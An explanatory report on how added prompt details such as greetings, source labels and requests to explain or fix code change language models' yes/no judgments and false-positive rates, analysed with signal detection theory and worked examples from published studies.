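# How irrelevant or redundant prompt details change language model answers and add false positives

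## Extra prompt details and how false positives are counted

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text in response to a written instruction called a prompt. Companies and researchers also use these models to check whether a social media post is abusive, a piece of code has a bug, or a bibliography entry is invented. People often add details to the prompt beyond the question itself, and these can change the model's answer even when the correct answer stays the same. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity. In a yes/no task, the changes may lean in one direction, so that across thousands of cases the model gives more or fewer false positives, which are "yes" answers where the correct answer is "no".

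### One question and four additions

Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances wants to find the customer messages that report a safety hazard. The prompt reads "Does this message report a safety hazard? Answer yes or no", and the message follows. An employee who wants to be careful, or who is just experimenting, might add any one of these lines:

- "Use common sense."
- "The messages come from a forum about recalled products."
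- "Explain your answer."
- "Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar."

A prompt detail is any part of a prompt that someone could remove without changing the correct answer. For example, a message about a smoking toaster is a hazard report with or without an added line about honey. Experimenters use the version without the added line, called the neutral prompt, as their baseline.

"Use common sense" is a redundant detail because it restates what the task already implies. The honey line is an irrelevant detail because it has no bearing on the correct answer. The other two are harder to classify. Neither changes whether a given message reports a hazard, but both can affect the model's answer. A forum about recalled products presumably contains more hazard reports than an ordinary support inbox, so mentioning the forum suggests that "yes" will be right more often, and a sensible human sorter would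 lean toward "yes" on a doubtful message. The request for an explanation changes what the model writes. If the reasons come before the verdict, they become part of the text the model uses to produce the verdict.

A detail that looks harmless can still carry information, and models do react to such information. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models (models that had only been through initial training) and their post-trained versions, which developers had turned into assistants, judge whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Some prompts stated what share of the texts was AI-written. An ideal judge would shift the odds of its answer by as much as the stated odds changed. The base models shifted by less than that, and most of the post-trained ones by more. Some shift was therefore correct, and the errors were in its size. A change in the answers after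 someone adds a detail does not by itself show that the model made a mistake.

Even a greeting might affect a model's answer. Cohen (2024), in *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question*, reports a guess by the researcher Abel Salinas that a greeting could tilt a model toward what it learned from question-and-answer sites such as Quora, where people often write "hello" and "thank you." The guess is not based on an experiment.

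### The four outcomes of a yes/no test

A model flags a case when it answers "yes" to whether something is present. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the thing is actually present and whether the model flags the case.

| | Model flags the message | Model does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Hazard absent | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

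Four shares summarise the counts in the table:

- Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative cases that the model flags: false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives).
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).
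- The base rate is the share of truly positive cases in the data.

People mix up FPR and precision all the time. An FPR of 20% does not mean that 20% of the flags are wrong. It means that the model flags 20% of the harmless messages, and how many wrong flags that makes depends on how many harmless messages there are. Recall and FPR each use a single row of the table, so a change in the base rate alone leaves both of them where they were. Precision uses the "flags" column and mixes the two rows. With *b* for the base rate:

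precision = (recall × *b*) ÷ (recall × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect faulty bibliography entries, such as those with a made-up title or the wrong authors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly the same recall, 92% and 91%, but Sonnet flagged 16% of the valid entries and DeepSeek flagged 70%. A little over half of the entries were faulty, which by the formula above gives precisions of about 87% and 61%. If only 5% of the entries were faulty, the precisions would be about 23% and 6%. Kim and colleagues conclude that FPR, more than recall, limits where people can use such a checker, because a person has to review every flag.

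### Threshold and discrimination

When an added line raises the FPR, there are two quite different things that may have happened. The line may have lowered the model's decision threshold, which is how much evidence the model needs before it flags a case. Or it may have damaged discrimination, which is how well the model separates positive from negative cases, whatever its threshold. Psychologists met the same problem in studies of hearing and memory, and they use signal detection theory to take the two apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the usual formulas (they write "hit rate" for recall and "false-alarm rate" for FPR):

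d′ = z(recall) − z(FPR)

c = −½[z(recall) + z(FPR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which is centered at 0 and measured in standard deviations. The point z(*p*) has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Half of the area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies to the left of 1, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

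The formulas assume that each message gives the model some amount of evidence for a hazard. This evidence follows a bell curve around an average of 0 for harmless messages and around a higher average, d′, for hazard reports. The model flags every message whose evidence is above a threshold *t*. The FPR is the share of harmless messages above *t*, so z(FPR) = −*t*. Recall is the share of hazard reports above *t*, so z(recall) = d′ − *t*. Subtracting z(FPR) from z(recall) leaves d′, the distance between the two averages. Averaging the two z-values and flipping the sign gives c = *t* − d′/2, which is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c means the model leans toward "no", a negative c means it leans toward "yes", and d′ = 0 means it cannot tell the two groups apart.

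A language model's evidence for its answer can sometimes be measured directly. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for models that moderate online content, compares the probability that a model assigns to "flag" with the probability it assigns to "do not flag". Some commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so only their yes/no answers are available.

In an invented example, the appliance maker's model has a recall of 70% and an FPR of 20% with the neutral prompt. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and z(20%) is −0.84, d′ is about 1.37. The employee then adds a line to the prompt. Suppose the line lowers the threshold without changing d′, and the FPR rises to 35%. Recall must then rise to about 84%. The company runs both prompts on 10,000 messages, of which 5% (500) report a hazard.

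| | Neutral prompt | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | about 84% |
| FPR | 20% | 35% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.30 |
| Hazards found (of 500) | 350 | 418 |
| False positives (of 9,500) | 1,900 | 3,325 |
| Precision | about 16% | about 11% |

With the added line, the model finds 68 more hazards but produces 1,425 more false positives, or about 21 wasted checks for each extra hazard. Nobody at the company chose this tradeoff, which could well be worthwhile if the hazard is a toaster that catches fire, but would be a poor one if the company were looking for messages to use in an advertisement.

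If an added line instead raises the FPR to 35% while recall stays at 70%, d′ falls from 1.37 to 0.91. The company gets the same 1,425 extra false alarms but no additional true positives. The FPR alone can't distinguish this case from the one in the table, so an experiment on added details needs truly positive cases as well as truly negative ones. The distinction also affects the fix, because a stricter threshold can undo a threshold shift but can't restore lost discrimination.

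Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt in the judge's instructions affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. System prompts, the standing instructions that developers place ahead of a user's message, seem to affect language models in a similar way. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the two formulas to refusals by 13 models and found larger and more consistent effects on c than on d′.

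The formulas assume that the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups. If the widths differ, d′ will change even when only the threshold moves, and an experimenter could mistake the threshold shift for a change in discrimination. A single pair of recall and FPR values isn't enough to check this assumption. That requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings or the probabilities that Hu reads. A smaller problem is that z is infinite when a share is exactly 0% or 100%. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases in each group before calculating the shares.

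### The early studies, 2023 and 2024

Prompt sensitivity became a research topic before most people used models as detectors, and the best-known early results are about accuracy (the share of all answers that are correct) rather than false positives. The models tested in that work are now several generations old.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, October 2023) tested formatting changes that leave a prompt's meaning untouched, such as different separators, capital letters and spacing. The prompts were "few-shot", meaning they included a few solved examples before the case to be answered. On Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed between formats by up to 76 percentage points, though this maximum is often quoted without the words "up to". The sensitivity remained with larger models, more solved examples and instruction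 tuning (extra training in following instructions). A format that worked well for one model was also only a weak guide to what would work for another, so it is doubtful that comparing models on one arbitrary format means much.

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested additions closer to the irrelevant details this report covers. They ran ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of late 2023) and three sizes of Llama 2 on 11 tasks, including detecting sarcasm, toxic comments and bad grammar, for 11,000 answers per version of the prompt. Some versions added "Hello.", "Howdy!" or a single space at the start, and others added "Thank you." or a space at the end. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers as far as the settings allowed. Adding one space at either end changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers. Rewording the question as a command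 usually changed more answers than any of the greetings did.

Accuracy varied most for Llama-2-7B, the smallest model. It answered 42% of the items correctly with the baseline prompt, 35% when the prompt ended with a remark that the user would not tip, and 53% when the user promised a $10 tip. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed between 78.0% and 78.3% across all the tipping variants. Salinas and Morstatter suspected that the answers that changed were on items that also confuse people. They tested this on toxic comments, each rated by at least 100 people, and found mostly weak correlations. The strongest correlations were in the opposite direction, meaning that the model's answers tended to change more on comments that people agreed about.

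Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews the work since then and reports that scale and standard instruction tuning raise average performance but leave much of this sensitivity in place, though researchers dispute how much of it comes from the way answers are scored. Sadrieh also tested four models and found that a single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. The interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example, which makes it hard to predict from a few trial cases how a new line in the prompt will affect the other cases.

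### What accuracy leaves out

More than 500 of ChatGPT's answers changed when Salinas and Morstatter added a space to the prompt, but accuracy only fell from 78.6% to 78.5% with the space at the start and 78.4% with it at the end. Nearly as many answers must have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so measuring only accuracy would have missed these changes.

In a yes/no task, accuracy counts a miss and a false positive as the same error, so it can hide a shift from one to the other. Suppose the employee in the invented example first tries the added line on a balanced test set of 5,000 hazard reports and 5,000 harmless messages. Accuracy falls from 75% to about 74.3%, a change most people would accept, but false positives rise from 1,000 to 1,750 while misses fall from 1,500 to about 820. On the real pile, where 5% of the messages are hazard reports, the same line lowers accuracy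 from 79.5% to about 66%. Accuracy is no better a guide there, since a model that never flagged anything would score 95%.

In real tests too, a prompt's length can change the mix of errors while barely changing accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, using marking prompts of three lengths and with the reference answer provided. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompt and 96.0% with the longest, but the share of errors that were false positives (wrong answers accepted) fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. The short prompt produced roughly 330 false positives and 76 false negatives, against 249 and 226 with the long one. For one model, gpt-oss 120b, accuracy went from 97.9% to 97.6%, while false positives dropped from 16 to 4 and false negatives rose from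 9 to 25.

The added text made the models stricter here, so extra words don't always produce more false positives. The long prompt also contained marking rules, solved examples and a procedure to follow, which is much more than a reminder to use common sense. The answer key was based partly on agreement among the models under test, which makes the accuracy figures less reliable. But the shift from one kind of error to the other is probably too large to be explained by the answer key alone.

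Accuracy can also hide differences in false positives between models. On Hu's moderation benchmark, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 86.4% and gpt-5.4-mini had 85.6%. Qwen flagged 18.6% of the harmless items and missed 8.7% of the harmful ones, while gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. A site whose human reviewers already have more flags than they can read would want gpt-5.4-mini, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

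## Naming the domain or source of the data

The employee at the appliance maker might tell the model that the messages "come from a forum about recalled products". People often add such labels, for example that posts come from a far-right forum or that a text is a radiology report. A label can change the probability the model assigns to a hazard before it processes the message.

### How a label can act as evidence

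The message "The side of my toaster got very hot, so I unplugged it" could be a hazard report or just a remark about toasters. If, say, 40% of hazard reports and 10% of harmless messages contain wording like this, the wording is four times as likely in a hazard report as in a harmless message.

In an ordinary inbox with a base rate of 5%, 1,000 messages include 50 hazard reports and 950 harmless messages. The wording turns up in 20 of the hazard reports and 95 of the harmless messages, so a message that contains it has a 20 in 115 chance of being a hazard report, or about 17%. If the base rate on the forum is 40%, the wording turns up in 160 of 400 hazard reports and 60 of 600 harmless messages, so the chance is 160 in 220, or about 73%. A model that answers "yes" above 50% would therefore give the same message about the toaster a "no" in the inbox and a "yes" on the forum.

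Bayes' theorem gives the same result in one line:

odds after reading = likelihood ratio × odds before reading

The odds of a hazard are its probability divided by the probability of no hazard, and the likelihood ratio is the "four times" in the example. It turns odds of 1 to 19 (5%) into 4 to 19 (17%), and odds of 2 to 3 (40%) into 8 to 3 (73%). "Yes" is the better answer only when the likelihood ratio exceeds (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*, where *b* is the base rate. This threshold is 19 at a base rate of 5% and 1.5 at 40%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies this arithmetic to tools that predict violent re-arrest. For half of its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, such a tool must flag people who will be re-arrested at 99 times the rate at which it flags everyone else.

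A source label could raise false positives because the model has learned in training what such sources tend to contain. It would then start from a higher probability of "yes" and need less evidence to give that answer. This lowers the decision threshold, so FPR and recall would rise together even if discrimination stayed the same.

The measures d′ and c give a rough idea of the base rate a model is acting on. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is e to the power of c × d′. Mistakes are fewest when this equals (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*, which means:

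c × d′ = ln[(1 − *b*) ÷ *b*]

In the appliance maker's invented example, d′ was 1.37 and c was 0.16 with the neutral prompt, which corresponds to a base rate of about 45%. The added line moved c to −0.30, which corresponds to about 60%. The true share was 5%, so the model was flagging far too readily even before anyone added anything. (A model that treats a miss as worse than a false alarm would give the same numbers, and its yes/no answers can't separate the two explanations.)

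### When the shift is a mistake

A higher FPR after a label isn't always an error. The table below is for a model with the same d′ of 1.37, with its threshold set for an assumed base rate of 5% or 40%. Assuming 5% gives an FPR of about 0.2% and a recall of 7%, while assuming 40% gives an FPR of 16% and a recall of 65%. Each cell shows the total mistakes in 10,000 messages, with the false positives in brackets.

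| True base rate | Model assumes 5% | Model assumes 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 490 (22) | about 1,730 (1,550) |
| 40% | about 3,730 (14) | about 2,380 (980) |

If the messages really do come from a forum where 40% report hazards, the label removes more than a third of the mistakes, even though the FPR goes up about seventyfold. If the true share is still 5%, the same label more than triples the mistakes. (Total mistakes is also a crude goal here, since few safety teams would be happy to find 35 hazards out of 500.)

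The label does harm when it moves the model's assumed base rate further from the truth. The label may be wrong, or it may be true but out of date, for example because a colleague has already removed the obvious hazard reports. The model may also overestimate how common hazard reports are in that source. Another risk is that the model counts the same evidence twice. If half the messages mention the recall, the model may already have taken the source into account, in which case naming it should change very little.

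Models handle base rates poorly even when the prompt states them. Most of the post-trained models that Laubrock tested shifted their odds by more than the stated change. For example, a model that shifted its log-odds by one and a half times the right amount would treat a rise in the base rate from 5% to 40% as a rise to 70%. A source label gives no number, so the model also has to estimate the base rate before using it.

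If domain labels affect answers by suggesting a base rate of positives, naming a source with many positives should raise both recall and FPR, naming a source with few should lower both, and a label unrelated to the base rate should change neither. A search found no experiments that change only the domain label and report the FPR. The studies below either change other things along with the label or measure something else, though one comes close.

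### "Entity" or "product"

The closest study is an early experiment on entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. A false positive here means judging two different products to be the same. In *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching*, Peeters and Bizer (2023) gave a March 2023 version of ChatGPT 433 pairs of product offers, 50 matching and 383 non-matching. They chose a benchmark in which most pairs were hard cases. Some prompts used general wording, asking about "entity" descriptions, and others used domain wording, asking about "product" descriptions.

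Peeters and Bizer also varied the rest of the question. They asked either whether the two descriptions "match" or whether they "refer to the same real-world product" (or "entity"), and they either left the form of the answer open or required "Yes" or "No". They report precision and recall, from which we can work out the number of false positives. For example, a recall of 100% and a precision of 49.5% mean that the model flagged all 50 matches and 51 non-matching pairs.

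| Rest of the prompt | False positives, "entity" | False positives, "product" | Matches found, "entity" / "product" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "same real-world", open answer, title only | 51 | 20 | 50 / 49 |
| "same real-world", yes/no, title only | 29 | 20 | 50 / 49 |
| "match", open answer, title only | 21 | 31 | 49 / 49 |
| "match", yes/no, title only | 16 | 17 | 49 / 49 |
| "match", yes/no, brand and title | 12 | 15 | 47 / 48 |
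| "match", yes/no, brand, title and price | 14 | 35 | 35 / 42 |

The domain wording lowered false positives in both prompts with "same real-world" and raised them in all four with "match", though two of those increases were tiny. In the last row, recall rose from 70% to 84% and the FPR from 3.7% to 9.1%, but d′ was about 2.3 with either wording, so the change was almost entirely a threshold shift.

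The base rate seems unlikely to explain this, because the word "product" doesn't indicate how many pairs match. The word is also nearly redundant, since the listings clearly describe products. It may change what counts as a match. Two cameras from the same maker might "match" in a loose sense without being the same real-world product. The experiment can't confirm this, since it covers one model and one small set of pairs.

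The follow-up, *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (Peeters, Steiner and Bizer, 2023), tested more models but reports less about the kinds of error. It compared a short and a long question, among other prompts, on six datasets of products and publications. The short question was "Do the two product descriptions match?", and the long one asked whether both descriptions refer to the same real-world product. The general wording of each question used "entity" instead of "product".

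For the publication data, the domain wording had "publication" in place of "product". The six models in the 2025 version of the paper include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all of them now old. The tables give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so F1 alone doesn't determine the FPR. A fall in F1 could come from more false positives or more misses.

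Each of the six models answered each question in an open form and a yes/no form, which gives 12 comparisons of domain and general wording for "same real-world" and 12 for "match". Averaged over the datasets, domain wording had the higher F1 in 11 of the "same real-world" comparisons but only 4 of the "match" comparisons. Some differences were large. With open answers, domain wording raised GPT-4o's F1 from 55.8% to 80.3% on the "same real-world" question and lowered Llama 3.1's from 63.4% to 36.9% on the "match" question. The scoring may explain part of these differences, because Peeters and colleagues counted any answer without the word "yes" as a "no". GPT-4's scores varied much less across all the prompts than those of the other five models.

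Researchers still treat domain wording in prompts as an open choice. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (Bopardikar, Wang and Zou, 2025) suggests that such wording may help by supplying "implicit semantic priors", or background expectations about meaning, but could make the prompt less general.

### Slang from extremist forums

The name of an extremist forum suggests that positives are common, at least if the task is to spot extremist slang. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) tested this task on posts from the misogynist forum Incels and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. A statistical method picked out 3,050 candidate words per platform. Experts in the rhetoric of these groups accepted 1,401 of the Incels words and 399 of the Stormfront words as in-group language, meaning words that signal membership, so the base rates among the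 candidates were about 46% and 13%.

Seven models then judged each word: two sizes of Gemma 2, two of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 (8B), Llama 3.3 (70B) and Mixtral. There were four prompt conditions:

- **Definition:** the prompt defined in-group language and gave the word.
- **Instructions:** the prompt gave the guidance that the human experts had received, including the platform's name and ideology and examples of valid and invalid words. It also cast the model as an expert sociologist.
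- **One example:** the prompt added one post from the platform that contained the word.
- **Ten examples:** the prompt added ten such posts.

Llama 3.3 had the highest F1 on both platforms, 64.4% for Stormfront and 80.0% for Incels. Full instructions raised F1 over the bare definition by 9.5% on Stormfront and 10.0% on Incels. Adding posts did not consistently raise it further. For most models on both platforms, the posts increased recall and lowered precision. Because the list of words was fixed, this means they produced more false positives and a higher false positive rate.

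De Kock and colleagues suggest that the prompt may have linked the word to the group by indicating that the posts came from the platform. This fits the base-rate explanation well, but it is a conjecture, because the example posts and the statement of their source were added together. The instructions without posts also named the platform, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding the name.

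The posts themselves could have had the same effect. "Permeated" is one of the ordinary words that the experts rejected, and it may well look like slang after ten posts from a white-supremacist forum. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the same posts with and without the forum's name.

The step from definition to instructions introduces the name, but it also changes several other things. The instructions told the reader to include borderline words, which is a direct request for a lower threshold. Leniency may also raise F1. A model that flagged every candidate would score about 63% on Incels but only 23% on Stormfront, because the base rates differ.

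All 3,050 candidates for a platform came from that platform, so naming the source could not by itself help a model tell slang from ordinary words. It could only make the model more or less likely to answer "yes" across all candidates. The same is true whenever one label covers a whole dataset, unless the label changes how the model interprets individual cases.

Context also affected Llama 3.3's answers in a separate task, where it had to define words that the experts had confirmed as slang. For Incels, 44.7% of its definitions were correct with only a general task description, and 90.3% were correct with full instructions and ten posts. The posts clearly held information about what the words meant, but they could also mislead. For "apache", which the forum uses for a transphobic meme, all ten posts happened to be about actual helicopters.

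### Domain criteria for medical summaries

Many prompts name the domain and then explain what matters in it. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared generic prompts with domain-specific ones in a system that checks AI-written medical summaries. The system flags summary sentences that the source does not support and important source sentences that the summary seems to have left out. For these omission flags, GPT-5-mini rated how important each source sentence was and judged whether the summary covered it.

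Even the generic prompts named a role and a document type, such as "clinician" and "patient-doctor dialogue". The domain-specific prompts replaced one-line definitions with detailed criteria. In the prompt for chest X-ray reports, a normal finding counted as essential only if it was the main conclusion. The comparison therefore tests the effect of added criteria and cannot isolate the effect of naming the domain alone.

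| Dataset | Omission flags, generic prompts | Omission flags, domain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray reports) | 26.4% | 21.7% |
| SumPubMed (biomedical articles) | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| ACI-Bench (doctor–patient conversations) | 29.3% | 33.0% |
| MIMIC-BHC (hospital stays) | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Priv-DS (discharge records) | 65.7% | 65.8% |

The percentages are shares of all source sentences, so they measure how much a clinician has to review, not the FPR. Other figures in the study show that most of the change on two of the datasets came from false positives. On MIMIC-CXR, the average share of a document's omissions that the system missed rose only from 2.0% to 2.6%, so nearly all the flags that disappeared must have been false positives. On ACI-Bench, the system flagged more sentences but missed slightly more omissions (6.3% against 5.7%), so the extra flags were mostly false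 positives too. The ACI-Bench result is uncertain because each split has only 37 test documents.

Bedi and colleagues also used labeled examples to reset the system's thresholds for each prompt, keeping the risk of missed errors under a fixed limit. This calibration should cancel most of a simple threshold shift. The remaining changes on MIMIC-CXR and ACI-Bench therefore probably reflect how well the system separates errors from correct text, which improved on X-ray reports and perhaps worsened on conversations. On SumPubMed, the share of omissions missed rose from 7.4% to 10.3%, so some of the saving there came from letting more errors through, though still within the limit.

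### Effects that do not come from the base rate

An older method shows that domain information can help even when the base rate plays no part. A model normally classifies a text by comparing the probabilities of the possible labels given the text. *GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) instead compares the probability of the text given each of several descriptions, such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race". The method gives every label the same starting probability, so the word "Reddit" can't signal that hate speech is common and can affect only how probable the model rates the post's wording.

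Domain and source information mostly helped in this set-up. With GPT-J, a small model from 2021, and one description per label, it raised macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on eight of the nine datasets where the score changed. On posts from a white-supremacist forum, the score rose from 50.2% to 55.8%. In the ordinary set-up, the same kind of information lowered the score on ten of the twelve datasets where it changed, including the forum posts, where it fell from 17.4% to 14.7%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a description followed by a text looks more like the material these models were trained on. They used models without instruction tuning, so their result may be weak evidence of how a current assistant responds to a source label.

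A label can also bring in expectations about the author. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. It kept the statements fixed and changed only the stated author, so it tests a source label much more cleanly than the slang study. All four models agreed less when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". Compared with the version with no stated author, the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, 6.18%, and its agreement on international relations fell by 24.43%.

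In one case, Deepseek Reasoner gave a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. The model wasn't estimating how often such statements are true. If a site flagged statements that scored below a cutoff, a drop like this would produce extra flags for authors described as Chinese. Germani and Spitale measured agreement on contested questions, many of which have no correct answer, so their results can't show how many of those flags would be false positives.

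## Asking the model to reason, use common sense, explain or repair

Other added lines tell the model how to do the job. People often treat four such requests as interchangeable ways to make a model more careful, but they affect its output differently:

- **"Use common sense"** calls for no extra text. It is a redundant detail, and all it can change is the verdict.
- **"Think step by step"** leads the model to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.
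- **"Explain your answer"** calls for a justification, which may come before or after the verdict.
- **"Suggest a fix"** calls for a repair, such as corrected code, and usually applies only when the model has found a problem.

Explanations and fixes are part of the required output, so requests for them aren't strictly redundant. An explanation that comes after the verdict can't change it, but the request for that explanation is in the prompt from the start, so the request can still have an effect. (Many newer models reason before they write any visible answer, so some reasoning may come first even then.)

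### Explanations and fixes in code review

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested requests to explain and to fix on more than 700 small programming tasks. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The tasks came from three public collections called HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Five models read the requirement and one of the programs, without running it, and answered whether the code met the requirement. There were three prompts:

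- **Verdict only:** answer "yes" or "no".
- **Explanation:** answer "yes" or "no", then briefly explain why.
- **Explanation and fix:** answer "yes" or "no" and, if the answer is "no", explain what is wrong and then correct the code.

Jin and Chen call the rejection of correct code a false negative, because "yes" in their question means that the code is correct. Here it counts as a false positive, because a code reviewer looks for defects. The table gives the false-positive rate on HumanEval and, in brackets, the share of buggy programs that the model accepted.

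| Model | Verdict only | Explanation | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% (2.4%) | 58.5% (0%) | 73.2% (0%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% (2.4%) | 34.1% (1.2%) | 36.0% (0.6%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% (8.5%) | 23.2% (7.3%) | 34.1% (5.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.3% (17.1%) | 86.6% (6.7%) | 84.1% (6.1%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9% (6.7%) | 31.1% (14.6%) | 48.8% (4.9%) |

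With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43, and accepted no buggy programs instead of 4. On MBPP, the request for an explanation alone raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 35.9% to 74.1% and its recall from 96.3% to 100%. Half of the programs in this test were buggy. If only 10% were, precision would fall from about 23% to 13% at the same rates.

Asking for an explanation affected the models differently. Mistral Small rejected less correct code on all three collections when it had to explain its answer, but it accepted more buggy code on two of them. Compared with the explanation prompt, asking for a fix raised the false positive rate (FPR) on all three collections for every model except Llama, which was already rejecting more than 85% of the correct programs.

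Most of this looks like a lower threshold for reporting a defect, since the models usually accepted less buggy code as they rejected more correct code. On MBPP, for example, Claude's FPR rose from 58.5% with the shortest prompt to 62.3% with the longest, while its recall rose from 93.4% to 94.6%, so its d′ stayed at 1.29. GPT-4o's d′ is harder to estimate because the model caught every buggy HumanEval program with the longer prompts. Llama also became worse at telling buggy code from correct code. On the 40 QuixBugs tasks, it rejected 77.5% of the correct programs and only 70% of the buggy ones when given the longest prompt.

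In all three prompts the verdict came first, so GPT-4o rejected the code before writing any explanation. The request alone must have shifted its verdicts. Jin and Chen suggest that asking for repairs biases a model toward finding faults. The wording may also have hinted at the answer, since the longest prompt included instructions for what to do after a "no" but none for a "yes". Testing a prompt that required as much work after a "yes" as after a "no" would help to separate the two explanations.

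Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. When Jin and Chen reran the longest prompt for a later experiment, Claude's FPR on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%. Those changes are about as large as the prompt's effects on these two models. The results for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral barely changed in the second run, so their increases are much more convincing.

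### Working through the requirement first

Jin and Chen's earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), tested similar prompts on correct programs only. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt, 22.0% when it also had to explain, and 11.0% when it also had to suggest a fix. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 78.0%, 69.5% and 67.0% with the same prompts. The 2026 results show the same trend at different rates. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o rejected nearly half of the correct programs in 2025 and about a quarter in 2026, so the rejection rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

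The 2025 study also tested two prompts that asked for analysis before the verdict and did not ask for a fix. One told the model to list everything the requirement specifies and then check the code against each item. The other told it to summarize what the program should do and what the code does, then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the checklist and to 85.4% with the comparison.

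The gains were less consistent elsewhere. On MBPP, the checklist lowered GPT-4o's acceptance from 63.7% to 48.3%, and the comparison lowered Gemini's from 66.5% to 62.5%. More seriously, the test contained no buggy programs, so higher acceptance could reflect either better discrimination or a more lenient threshold.

### What the explanations contain

A team that asks for explanations probably wants to use them to catch bad verdicts. In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of wrongly rejected programs by their main complaint:

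| Complaint about a correct program | Share |
|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 14.1% |
| The code goes wrong at a boundary, for example with "<" in place of "≤" | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% |
| Everything else, including style and speed | 12.8% |

The complaints about logic were often too vague to check and gave no example of an input that would make the program fail. An invented requirement is easier to catch, since anyone can compare it with the task. But the model wrote all of these complaints after its verdict, so they may be justifications for a "no" that had some other cause.

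Some explanations contradicted the verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to look for these contradictions in the answers of all five models. It found 61 in its own answers, and in 93% of them it had rejected the program and then described it as correct. Gemini had 147, and in 88% of them it had accepted the program and then listed faults in it. Checking for contradictions would catch only a small share of GPT-4o's wrong rejections, since it made more than 1,000 with the two longer prompts.

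Models also sometimes explained correct rejections poorly. When they rightly rejected a buggy program, their explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and collection, but identified the kind of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom figure is not very impressive, because "incorrect output" is easy to guess.

### Testing the model's own fix

A proposed fix has one advantage over an explanation, which is that someone can run it. Jin and Chen use this in what they call a Fix-guided Verification Filter. When a model rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, the filter runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement. There are four possible results:

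- **Both versions pass and behave the same.** The fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to "yes".
- **The original passes and the fix fails.** The model has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to "yes".
- **The original fails and the fix passes.** The model has repaired a real bug, so the "no" stands.
- **Both versions fail.** The filter goes back to the collection's own tests and lets the model judge again with the failed tests in view, up to two times. If that settles nothing, the "no" stands.

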